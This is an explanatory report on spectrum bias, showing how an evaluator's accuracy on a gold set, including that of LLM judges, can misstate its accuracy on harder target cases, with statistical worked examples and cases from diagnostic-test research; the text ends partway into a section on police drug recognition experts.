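# Evaluator accuracy on hard cases and spectrum bias in gold sets

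## Gold sets, evaluators and the measures of accuracy

Organisations that rely on graders, whether people or AI systems, often test them first on a gold set, a collection of cases whose right answers they take as known. Spectrum bias is the error of assuming that accuracy measured on one mix of cases will hold for another. Suppose a grader marks 200 solutions to mathematics problems with known answers and gets 190 of the verdicts right, a score of 95%. It would be spectrum bias to assume that the grader will be equally accurate on problems that specialists dispute.

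The 95% score does not establish the grader's accuracy on the disputed problems. Because the 200 gold items are a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 98%, and that range covers only further items of the same kind. The score will be too high for the disputed problems if two conditions hold: the gold items are easier than those problems, and the grader's accuracy falls as problems get harder. If the gold items are just as hard, or if the grader does equally well on easy and hard problems, difficulty gives no reason to doubt the 95%. If accuracy falls with difficulty but the gold items are harder than the later problems, the score will be too low. The question here is how often both conditions hold in practice, and how large the error is when they do.

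A recent experiment comes close to this case. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten AI models grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. They varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning as well as the model, which gave them 60 graders with an average accuracy of 96.5%, or about 21 errors each. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the answers, at least 90% of them agreed on another 124, and they were more divided on the remaining 47. The unanimous answers account for none of each grader's errors and the 124 for roughly 2 to 12, so average accuracy on the 47 contested answers must be between about 60% and 82%. Part of that drop comes from sorting the answers by agreement, since graders who disagree cannot all be right. The labels are also partly circular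 because, outside the 47, the researchers took the graders' own majority verdict as the truth. A mistake that all 60 shared would therefore count as correct.

An evaluator is any person, model or procedure that decides whether a piece of work is correct, or which of two pieces is better. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. The target cases are the ones on which the evaluator will be used, and a gold item is a single case in the gold set. On crowdsourcing platforms, where requesters pay many people to do small tasks, gold items are mixed with the real work to estimate each worker's accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes this as a fundamental and widely used quality check. The answer key is the record of right answers. In programming, it may consist of automated tests that a program has to pass.

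A reference answer is a trusted solution that the evaluator is given for grading. The models in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment had one for every question, so much of their task was checking whether two answers matched. Problems that specialists dispute have no agreed reference answer, and an LLM judge without one may do badly on problems it cannot solve itself.

A set's case mix is its proportions of easy, medium and hard cases. The terms for what happens when the mix changes come from medicine, where researchers noticed that diagnostic tests could do worse in practice than in their first studies. Catalog of Bias, in *Spectrum bias*, describes the bias as studying a diagnostic test on a different range of people from its intended users. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect"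 because a test's performance really does vary between groups of people. Their example is a hypothetical pregnancy test, which would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Most women at the clinic are either definitely pregnant or, if they came as friends or relatives, very likely not. The community also includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. The difference in performance is the spectrum effect, and bias arises when someone quotes the clinic's figure for the community.

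### Counting an evaluator's errors

A single accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors were wrong solutions accepted and how many were correct solutions rejected. Suppose 150 of the 200 gold solutions were correct and 50 were wrong, and the grader gave the following verdicts.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | 147 | 3 | 150 |
| Solution is wrong | 7 | 43 | 50 |
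| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, here 147 of 150, or 98%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 43 of 50, or 86%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 92%. An evaluator that accepted everything would reach 75% plain accuracy on this set, because three quarters of the answers are correct, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

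In medicine, "positive" means diseased, so sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. For evaluators, this report uses "positive" for the good outcome, a correct answer. People confuse sensitivity with the positive predictive value, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct (147 of 154 in the table). Catalog of Bias makes this mistake in its entry, and a reader's comment below the entry corrects it.

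The direction of an evaluator's errors can shift while its accuracy barely changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that acceptances of wrong answers made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest instructions and 52.4% with the longest.

Plain accuracy can also favour the less useful evaluator. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses; the second caught 47 and passed 92%. Plain accuracy puts the second ahead, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common. Balanced accuracy puts the first ahead, 81% to 75%. (Violations are the "positive" class in this example, but swapping the classes leaves balanced accuracy unchanged.)

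Their main argument concerns comparisons between models. If a share x of a model's answers is correct, the evaluator accepts a share equal to sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. For the grader in the table, J is 0.84, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.4. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled as (J + 1)/2.

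Collot and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as stable across sets with different proportions of the two classes. This holds only if the cases within each class stay similar. Fifty solutions with a slip in the first line and fifty with a subtle gap late in a long proof both count as fifty wrong solutions, but few graders would catch both kinds of error equally often. Usher-Smith and colleagues make a similar point about patients, noting that illness mostly comes in degrees and that tests misclassify people near the diagnostic cut-off more often than others. Balanced accuracy corrects for the proportion of right and wrong answers in a gold set, but not for their difficulty.

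### Hard, ambiguous and mis-keyed items

When nearly everyone fails an item, the item may be hard, several answers may be defensible, or the answer key may be wrong. These three cases look the same in a table of results.

According to Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, 96.4% of examinees got question 30 wrong in the probability and statistics part of the 2022 Korean college entrance examination. Although the question was hard, it has a definite answer, 191, and a fairly small AI model found it in all five attempts when it could reason at length.

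ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, contains many photographs that are ambiguous because they show several objects but have a label that names only one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses a re-annotation of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in which about 30% have an acceptable label but show several labelled objects. A classifier that names one of the other objects gives a defensible answer but is marked wrong.

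*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistical reasoning, found errors in the answer key of a high-school statistics examination. The researchers took every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam materials. The key was wrong on questions 6 and 13. For question 6, it gave "neither type of inference" when the right answer was population inference. The other questions they checked were difficult, or depended on an image or on another question that the models had not seen.

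The share of universally failed items that are defective varies a good deal between collections. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them missed. Among those with a clear re-annotation, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole set, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for 23,250 questions about images. Twelve models all failed the same 695 questions. Human reviewers judged 27.8% of those defective, which included wrong keys, ambiguous questions and scoring programs that failed to recognise an equivalent answer, so most of the 695 may well have been difficult questions.

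Response patterns help somewhat to distinguish hard items from items with wrong answer keys. The few solvers who get a hard item right tend to be the strongest. A wrong key penalises those solvers, so success on the item correlates negatively with success on the rest of the test. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, use such negative correlations to choose items for human review. They also look for items on which middling solvers beat strong ones, which can happen when an item is ambiguous or graded incorrectly. Their statistic does not identify the cause, and an item that everybody fails yields no pattern.

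Hard cases and labeling errors also overlap. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to carry a wrong label, although the measure of ambiguity came from the same annotations, which may exaggerate the link. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) called for more theoretical work on how errors differ from hard cases. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a dataset for telling errors from legitimate disagreement in one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

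In validation, it matters whether an item is hard, wrongly keyed or ambiguous. Hard items with definite answers show whether an evaluator's accuracy falls with difficulty. If an item's answer key is wrong, a correct verdict is counted as an error, and an ambiguous item may have no single correct verdict.

### Ways of measuring difficulty

Difficulty here means how often capable solvers or evaluators get a case wrong. The most direct measure is the share of solvers who fail. Park and colleagues have this figure for 339 Korean exam questions, based on hundreds of thousands of candidates, and it existed before any AI model attempted the questions. The figure still depends on who took the exam.

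Expert ratings are easier to collect than candidates' failure rates, but coarser. The Korean examiners assign 3 or 4 points to each of these questions. When AI models answered without extended reasoning, the candidates' failure rate explained 27% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy, and the examiners' points explained 15%. With extended reasoning, the figures fell to 18% and 5%. The examiners' points could hardly have explained much more, because they take only two values.

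Other researchers use disagreement among annotators. In a set of questions about pictures, Guo counts an official answer as disputed when fewer than half of ten annotators gave it. Disagreement does not separate ambiguity from difficulty, and it misses items on which everyone makes the same mistake. Some builders of gold sets remove disputed items before they measure anything, which is called consensus filtering.

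The fourth measure is an estimated item parameter. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, estimates each solver's ability and each item's difficulty together from all the answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the solver's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. A solver one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time, and a solver two units below it succeeds 12% of the time. The estimate of b accounts for the solvers' ability, but it still describes difficulty for the kind of solver who supplied the answers.

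These measures can rank the same items differently. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated item difficulty from the results of thousands of language models and found little or no positive correlation with most human-based measures, but several of those measures were crude, such as question or answer length. Better measures agree more closely. In *RIDE* (2025), human ratings of mathematics problems had a rank correlation of −0.52 with models' accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect match. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between AI-rated difficulty and students' failure rate on 79 programming problems.

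The type of task also matters. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three AI models on five types of puzzle and found average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. On rook-placement puzzles, every model correlated closely with human difficulty, at 0.77 or above. On Sudoku, one model's correlation was only 0.17, but the interval was too wide to conclude much from it. The models agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with people.

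These comparisons all concern solving problems or rating how hard they are to solve, but judging someone else's work can be hard for different reasons. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 language models rate 1,600 news summaries on four qualities and compared them with eight human raters. They calculated an expected value for each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the quality being rated, and treated large departures from it as a sign that the case was hard to judge. People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but much less on which cases were hard to judge (0.089). When the researchers kept only the expert raters and the larger models, agreement on quality rose to 0.69, while agreement on difficulty stayed at 0.09.

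The models were small by current standards, and departures from a fitted model are a noisy measure, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. But some of the mismatch was systematic. Consistency was harder for the models to judge than for people, and coherence was easier. A gold set of summaries that people found easy to rate could therefore be hard for an LLM judge on one quality and easy on another.

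## How the mix of easy and hard cases changes measured accuracy

An evaluator's accuracy on a set of cases is the average of its accuracy on the easy, medium and hard cases, weighted by each group's share of the set. For example, an evaluator might be right on 95% of easy cases, 75% of medium ones and 55% of hard ones. If most of its gold items are easy but half of the target cases are hard, its accuracy will be higher on the gold set than on the target cases.

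| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's accuracy | 95% | 75% | 55% | |
| Share of gold set | 70% | 25% | 5% | 88% |
| Share of target cases | 20% | 30% | 50% | 69% |

The gold set overstates accuracy on the target cases by 19 points, although the evaluator is exactly as good at each kind of case in both sets. In general, let a_k be the accuracy in difficulty band k, g_k the band's share of the gold set and f_k its share of the target cases. Then

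overstatement = Σ (g_k − f_k) × a_k

In the example, the overstatement is 0.50 × 95 − 0.05 × 75 − 0.45 × 55 = 19 points. Because the shares in each set add up to one, raising accuracy by the same amount in every band would not change the overstatement, so accuracy affects it only through the drops between bands. Each drop is multiplied by the share of the gold set on its easier side minus the share of the target set on that side. The 20-point drop from easy to medium contributes 20 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 10 points, and the 20-point drop from medium to hard contributes 20 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 9.

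The numbers are invented, but test sets for LLM judges can have a similar mix. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning, with GPT-6 Astra and other models. They sorted 4,850 items from three public benchmarks by how many of 13 other LLM judges got each one wrong. All 13 were right on 68% of the items, one to nine were wrong on 26%, and at least ten were wrong on 6%.

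Accuracy can also drop sharply on hard cases. *RubricEval* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an answer meets a single requirement, using an easy set and a hard one. The stronger models reached around 90% balanced accuracy on the easy set. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, scored about 56% on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%.

Li and colleagues' results show how pooled accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. JEV scored 92.8% on 1,340 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a general test of preferences, and 81.3% on 270 pairs from JudgeBench, which concentrates on difficult questions with objectively correct answers. Its pooled accuracy was 90.9%. An earlier version of the study had the same 270 JudgeBench pairs but only 240 from RewardBench. With that mix, the same two accuracies would average about 87%. The researchers also tested a rule under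 which JEV passed its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. The share it passed on fell from 46.3% in the earlier version to 31.5% in the later one, although the rule didn't change. They attribute the drop mainly to the mix, so they report the two benchmarks separately.

### Sensitivity and specificity have their own mixes

Sensitivity is an average over positive cases and specificity an average over negative cases, so a change of setting can raise one and lower the other. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests from 1,320 women who came for routine screening and 461 who attended referral clinics after an earlier abnormal smear. Sensitivity for cancer or precancerous lesions rose from 70% in screening to 93% in the clinics, while specificity fell from 94% to 60%.

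Of the 355 women with disease, 285 were clinic patients, so the pooled sensitivity of about 88% is 18 points too high for screening. Most of the healthy women came from screening, so the pooled specificity of about 90% is only 4 points too low for screening. Some of the difference between the two settings arose because the readers knew the patients' histories. When two pathologists read the slides without that information and settled their disagreements, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the clinics, and specificity was 92% in screening and 77% in the clinics.

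The number of borderline cases can change a test's sensitivity and specificity even when the proportion of people with the disease stays the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test that estimates an underlying trait with some error, in populations where 20% of people had the disease. When the trait followed a single bell curve, many people were near the diagnostic cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When healthy and diseased people formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

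### When the better evaluator comes out behind

Case mix can also change which of two evaluators looks better. Evaluator A is stronger on easy cases and evaluator B on hard ones:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gold mix | Target mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 98% | 80% | 50% | 91.1% | 68.6% |
| Evaluator B | 93% | 80% | 65% | 88.35% | 75.1% |

A leads by 5 points on easy cases and trails by 15 on hard ones, so it scores higher on any set with more than three easy cases per hard case. The gold set has fourteen easy cases per hard case, so anyone choosing by gold score would pick A and lose 6.5 points of accuracy on the target cases.

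*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such a reversal. The paper places every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures the difference between two case mixes as the average distance items would have to move to turn one mix into the other (the Wasserstein distance, W). If the accuracy gap between two models changes by at most L points per unit of difficulty, a change of mix can alter their overall gap by at most L × W. A model that leads by more than L × W on the target mix must therefore also lead on the benchmark. The paper is about models that answer questions, but its proof uses only accuracy as a function of difficulty, so the result also holds for evaluators.

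If easy, medium and hard cases are assigned the values 0, 0.5 and 1, W is 0.475 for the two mixes in the table. L is 30 points, so the limit is 0.475 × 30 = 14.25 points. B's lead on the target cases is 6.5 points, which is below the limit, so a reversal can't be ruled out.

Li and colleagues' comparison gave a similar result. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), got 94.0% on RewardBench, while GPT-6 got 92.5%. On JudgeBench, Skywork got 71.1% and GPT-6 got 93.1%. In a mixture of the two sets, Skywork would lead only if fewer than about 6% of the pairs came from JudgeBench. Its 1.5-point lead on RewardBench could be partly chance, but its 22-point deficit on JudgeBench is far too large to be chance. The benchmarks differ in subject matter as well as difficulty.

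*RankLLM* (2026) gives models more credit for solving hard questions, based on the same concern that a different mix of questions can reverse a ranking. It is less clear how often this happens. In *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, plain average scores and abilities estimated with item response theory had a correlation of about 0.99 across 47 model configurations. This suggests that adjusting for difficulty rarely changes the broad order of models that differ widely in ability. However, the scores and ability estimates came from the same questions, so the comparison does not show what a different mix would do, and models with similar abilities could still change places despite a correlation of 0.99.

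### When the gold score is too high, too low or about right

The gold set always overstates accuracy if the evaluator is less accurate in each harder band and the gold set has a larger share of easier cases than the target set, wherever one draws the line between easier and harder. Swapping the two mixes makes the gold set understate accuracy instead. An evaluator validated on the 20/30/50 mix and then used on the 70/25/5 mix would score 69% on its gold set and 88% in use.

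Two different mixes can also give the same score. In the first example, a gold set of half easy and half hard cases would measure 75%, which is also the evaluator's accuracy on target cases that are all of medium difficulty. The two scores match only because accuracy falls by the same amount from easy to medium cases as from medium to hard ones.

Whether accuracy falls depends on the evaluator as well as the cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench, an older set of conversational questions, to 17% on JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40%. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, since a consistent judge can still be wrong, but it shows that the same change of test set can affect judges differently.

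### Difficulty for the evaluator

The bands in the formula have to reflect how hard cases are for the evaluator to judge, which may differ from how hard the problems look or how hard they are to solve. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard according to the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. Only 64 questions were labelled hard, so chance could explain some of the nine exceptions, but the labels still matched model accuracy poorly. If accuracy is the same across such bands, reweighting by them doesn't change measured accuracy, even when the target cases are much harder for the evaluator in some other way.

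RM-Bench, a test for reward models, varies how hard the answers are to judge without changing how hard the question is to solve. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the test's difficulty levels depend on how the answers are written. In easy pairs the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the worse answer is more elaborate. A judge that favours length or formatting will therefore do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

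Li and colleagues found that JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% on pairs with matching styles to 76.6% on the hard pairs, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Skywork scored 70.6% on the hard pairs. A gold set with few misleadingly written answers would therefore overstate the accuracy of JEV and Skywork much more than that of GPT-6.

Matching the gold set to the target cases by subject is not enough, because cases on the same subject can differ in difficulty. On RewardBench's pairs of programs, where the bug is visible in the text, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 99% to 100%. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where a judge has to trace what the code does, JEV scored 21.4 points lower than GPT-6. A gold set described only as "code" could contain either kind of case.

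### The Rasch model and the floor at chance

The Rasch model replaces the bands with a smooth curve. The probability of a correct verdict depends only on the evaluator's ability minus the case's difficulty (θ − b). Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of a correct verdict by about 2.7, so accuracy falls with difficulty for every evaluator. The model assumes this decline, so fitting it to a judge's verdicts does not by itself show that accuracy falls.

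The basic model lets accuracy approach zero on very hard items. An evaluator that has to choose between two verdicts would still be right about half the time by guessing. Sun and colleagues add a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions, which in its usual form gives

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly, 0.5 for a choice between two. With this floor, the accuracies of 95%, 75% and 55% correspond to easy items 2.2 units below the evaluator's ability, medium items level with it and hard items 2.2 units above it. In this model an accuracy of 55% is equivalent to knowing the answer to one case in ten and guessing the rest.

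Keeping the items and both mixes the same but changing the evaluator's ability gives very different errors:

| Ability relative to medium items | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gold mix | Target mix | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.4 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 2.2 points |
| +2.2 | 99.4% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 97.1% | 85.9% | 11.2 points |
| 0 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 88.0% | 69.0% | 19.0 points |
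| −2.2 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 50.6% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 12.0 points |

The gold set overstates accuracy only slightly for a very strong evaluator, which handles even the hard cases. The overstatement is larger for evaluators of middling strength and shrinks again for weak ones, which are already guessing on many of the hard cases. The top two evaluators score 99.5% and 97.1% on the gold set, but their error rates on the target cases are 2.7% and 14.1%. A high gold score therefore does not mean that the correction for case mix will be small.

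Under the Rasch model, with or without the floor, the evaluator with higher ability is more accurate on every item, so changing the mix of easy and hard cases cannot reverse a ranking. Evaluators A and B do not fit this model because their accuracy curves cross. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses a version that allows curves to cross by giving each judge its own slope α, so that success depends on α(θ − b). To reproduce the figures for A and B, A's slope would have to be roughly twice B's.

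Accuracy on hard items can also fall below chance. JEV and GPT-6 were each right on only 9.6% of the items that at least ten of the 13 other judges got wrong, whereas guessing between the two possible verdicts would have scored about 50%. This is partly because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so if most of them get an item wrong, another judge probably will too. Many of the labels were also questionable. In a subset that people re-examined, JEV and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the label on 26 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether answers are faithful to the evidence, and the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. Accuracy well below chance on the hardest gold items is a reason to check the labels before using the figure in the formula.

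### Reweighting needs hard items

If the gold set contains items from every band, reweighting can correct its score. The corrected score is the average of the accuracies in each band, weighted by the target shares, Σ f_k × a_k. In the example this gives 69% instead of 88%. But hard cases make up only 5% of the 200-item gold set, or 10 items, so a single verdict changes the measured accuracy on them by 10 points. If the true accuracy on hard cases is 55%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10), or about 16 points.

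Half of the target cases are hard, so half of that error carries over into the reweighted estimate. This gives the estimate a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily come out anywhere between 53% and 85%. The original 88% has a standard error of only about 2 points, but it estimates accuracy on the wrong mix of easy and hard cases. Methods that correct a score for a judge's known error rates have the same problem when those rates come from a gold set with few hard items.

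The shortage is easy to avoid when the gold set is first assembled. With 200 items drawn in the target proportions (40 easy, 60 medium and 100 hard), the standard error of overall accuracy would be about 3 points. Measuring accuracy on hard cases alone with a standard error of 5 points takes about 100 hard items, regardless of the number of easy ones.

Reweighting also requires knowing the shares of easy and hard cases in the target set. Target cases usually have no recorded answers, so their difficulty can't be measured by counting the evaluator's mistakes and has to be estimated from a substitute, such as disagreement among several judges. Errors in the shares change the result. If 40% of the target cases are hard instead of 50%, and easy cases make up the difference, accuracy rises by 4 points. Sun and colleagues recommend weighting every part of the difficulty scale equally when comparing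 two models with no knowledge of the target mix. They prove that this gives the best guarantee when the difference between the models could lie anywhere on the scale. Equal weighting is a neutral default for comparisons, but it isn't meant to predict how an evaluator will do on its actual cases.

If the gold set has no hard items, any accuracy figure for the target cases is an extrapolation. In the example, easy and medium cases contribute 0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 = 41.5 points to the target accuracy. If the evaluator does no worse than guessing on hard cases and no better than on medium ones, hard cases add between 25 and 37.5 points, for a total between 66.5% and 79%. Both limits rest on assumptions, and misleading answers could push the evaluator's accuracy below the lower one.

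Hard-case accuracy predicted from a fitted curve depends on the form of the curve. Suppose an evaluator is 95% accurate on easy cases and 75% accurate on medium ones. For cases that are harder by the same step again, a Rasch model with a floor at 50% predicts 55% accuracy, while one without the floor predicts 32%. Both models fit the easy and medium results perfectly, so those results can't show which prediction is right. The floor is more plausible for a two-way verdict. For an evaluator that has to locate the error in a proof, 32% may be closer because there are many ways to be wrong.

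Running the evaluator repeatedly on the same gold items does not make up for missing levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, an improvement confined to that range can go undetected however many times the model is run. Eight of the 25 benchmarks they examined had an empty range covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale, including HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems and a gap of 16.5%. They measured how hard the problems are for models to solve, so the gaps could be in different places for an evaluator judging the solutions.

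Even when a gold set has plenty of hard items, reweighting gives the right accuracy only if those items resemble the hard target cases. The formula uses the same accuracy for both sets within each difficulty band. If the evaluator gets 55% of the hard gold items right but only 50% of the hard target cases, and half the target cases are hard, the reweighted score will be 2.5 percentage points too high. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer gold items in each band.

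## Diagnostic tests that did worse in practice than in their first studies

Doctors have sometimes welcomed a diagnostic test because of good early results and later found it of little value. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to find out why and identified two problems. A study could include too narrow a range of patients with the disease or of patients without it, and the test result and the final diagnosis could influence each other.

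Their two examples were the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a dye test of white blood cells that doctors hoped would reveal bacterial infection, and the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many tumours release.

Levels of carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) depend on how advanced a cancer is. *The clinical significance of carcinoembryonic antigen in the plasma and tumors* (Van Nagell, Donaldson and colleagues, 1978) reported raised levels in about 30% of patients with endometrial cancer, 50% with ovarian cancer and 60% with cervical cancer, and more often at later stages. Inflammatory bowel disease can also raise CEA. A study that compared patients with advanced cancer and healthy volunteers would therefore overlook both the early cancers that the test misses and the false positives from bowel disease. According to *The use of carcinoembryonic antigen in the clinical management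 of patients* (1985), it took about 18 years to establish what the test was good for in colorectal cancer.

### How the choice of patients raises sensitivity and specificity

In *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Feinstein had already explained the first problem using an imaginary cancer test that actually responds to poor nutrition. Researchers try it on hospitalized cancer patients, who are often malnourished, and on healthy staff. Most of the patients test positive and most of the staff test negative, so sensitivity and specificity both look high. In general use, the test misses cancer in people who are still well nourished and gives false alarms for malnourished patients with other conditions, such as a stroke or chronic heart and lung disease.

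Some invented figures show how large the drop could be:

| | Share testing positive | Make-up of first study | Make-up in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, in hospital | 90% | All of the cancer group | Half of the cancer group |
| Cancer, no symptoms | 20% | None | Half of the cancer group |
| No cancer, healthy | 3% | All of the comparison group | Two thirds of the comparison group |
| No cancer, other wasting illness | 60% | None | One third of the comparison group |

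The first study would report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. In later use, sensitivity would be 55% and specificity 78%, although each kind of patient would respond to the test as before. These figures come from applying the case-mix formula separately to people with and without the disease.

The drops in sensitivity and specificity have separate causes. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, explain that studying only the "sickest of the sick" raises sensitivity but doesn't affect specificity, while using only the "wellest of the well" for comparison raises specificity but doesn't affect sensitivity. If researchers deliberately include too many borderline patients, both figures come out too low.

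One example is an ultrasound sign of Down syndrome, the absence of a visible nasal bone at 13 weeks. The sign gave 129 false alarms among 5,223 unaffected fetuses, a specificity of 97.5%. But the researchers had left out 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities, and 95 of those also lacked a visible nasal bone. If all 295 are included as fetuses without Down syndrome, specificity falls to 95.9% and the false-alarm rate rises from 2.5% to 4.1%.

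Leaving out uncertain results can have a larger effect. Newman and Kohn describe a study of 910 lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Sensitivity was 81% and specificity 84% when every scan had to be classed as positive or negative, but 98% and 92% when only the 254 clearest scans were counted.

Feinstein gives a similar example in which nurses judged by touch whether children had a fever. Of the 37 children whose temperature was 39°C or higher, the nurses recognised 15 (41%) as having a high fever, judged 19 to have a mild fever, and missed the fever in three. Excluding the mild-fever judgements raises sensitivity to 15 out of 18, or 83%. The higher figure is reasonable if nurses use a thermometer whenever they suspect a mild fever, but misleading if touch is the only check. Likewise, an evaluator's accuracy on clear cases is informative only if someone else will handle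 the unclear ones.

A test can also do worse in practice even if its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Feinstein considers a cancer test with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, used to screen a population where 150 in 100,000 people have cancer. Fewer than 1% of those who test positive would have the disease, because false positives from the many healthy people would far outnumber the true positives. This problem comes from the rarity of the disease rather than a different range of patients.

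### When the test helps to decide the diagnosis

Ransohoff and Feinstein's second problem can occur even when a study includes the right patients. If doctors use the test result to reach the diagnosis, the test will tend to agree with it, including in the hardest cases. The study's estimates of sensitivity and specificity will then both be too high.

Newman and Kohn give the example of blood tests for amylase and lipase, two enzymes that doctors measure when they suspect acute pancreatitis. A common definition of the disease requires two of three features, one of which is a high level of either enzyme, so studies that use this definition are partly comparing the tests with themselves. In a study of heart failure, two cardiologists made the diagnosis from medical records that included chest x-rays. As one would expect, an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of their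 diagnosis.

Adding milder cases would not solve this problem, and might hide it. Newman and Kohn note that the test and the reference diagnosis can both miss mild disease. The patient then counts as healthy, and the test's negative result is scored as correct. A gold set has the same weakness if its answer key comes from people or models that make the same mistakes as the evaluator.

### The urine dipstick

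*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs and colleagues, 1992), a study of a common urine test, largely avoided the second problem. It included 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered a urine analysis to diagnose or rule out an infection. The test was a dipstick that reacts to an enzyme from white blood cells and to nitrite, which many bacteria produce, and a reaction to either counted as positive. The reference was a laboratory urine culture.

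Before anyone ran the dipstick or the culture, the doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. The laboratory staff did not know what the doctors had written.

| Doctor's estimate of infection | Patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 107 | 92% |
| 50% or less | 259 | 56% |

The dipstick missed 8% of infections in the first group, whose patients had many of the typical symptoms, and 44% in the second group, whose cases were less obvious. The second group's figure is imprecise, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval for the share of infections detected, 79%, is still below the lower end for the first group, 82%. If the researchers had enrolled only patients with obvious symptoms, they would have reported that the dipstick misses 8% of infections.

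This makes the dipstick least reliable for ruling out infection in patients with few symptoms. A doctor who assumed the 92% figure applied to them might send some infected patients home untreated.

### Police officers and drug doses

The same pattern can occur when the evaluator is a person. Some American police officers train as drug recognition experts, who examine suspects to judge whether they are impaired and by which class of drug. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviewed the research that prosecutors commonly cite as evidence of the officers' accuracy.

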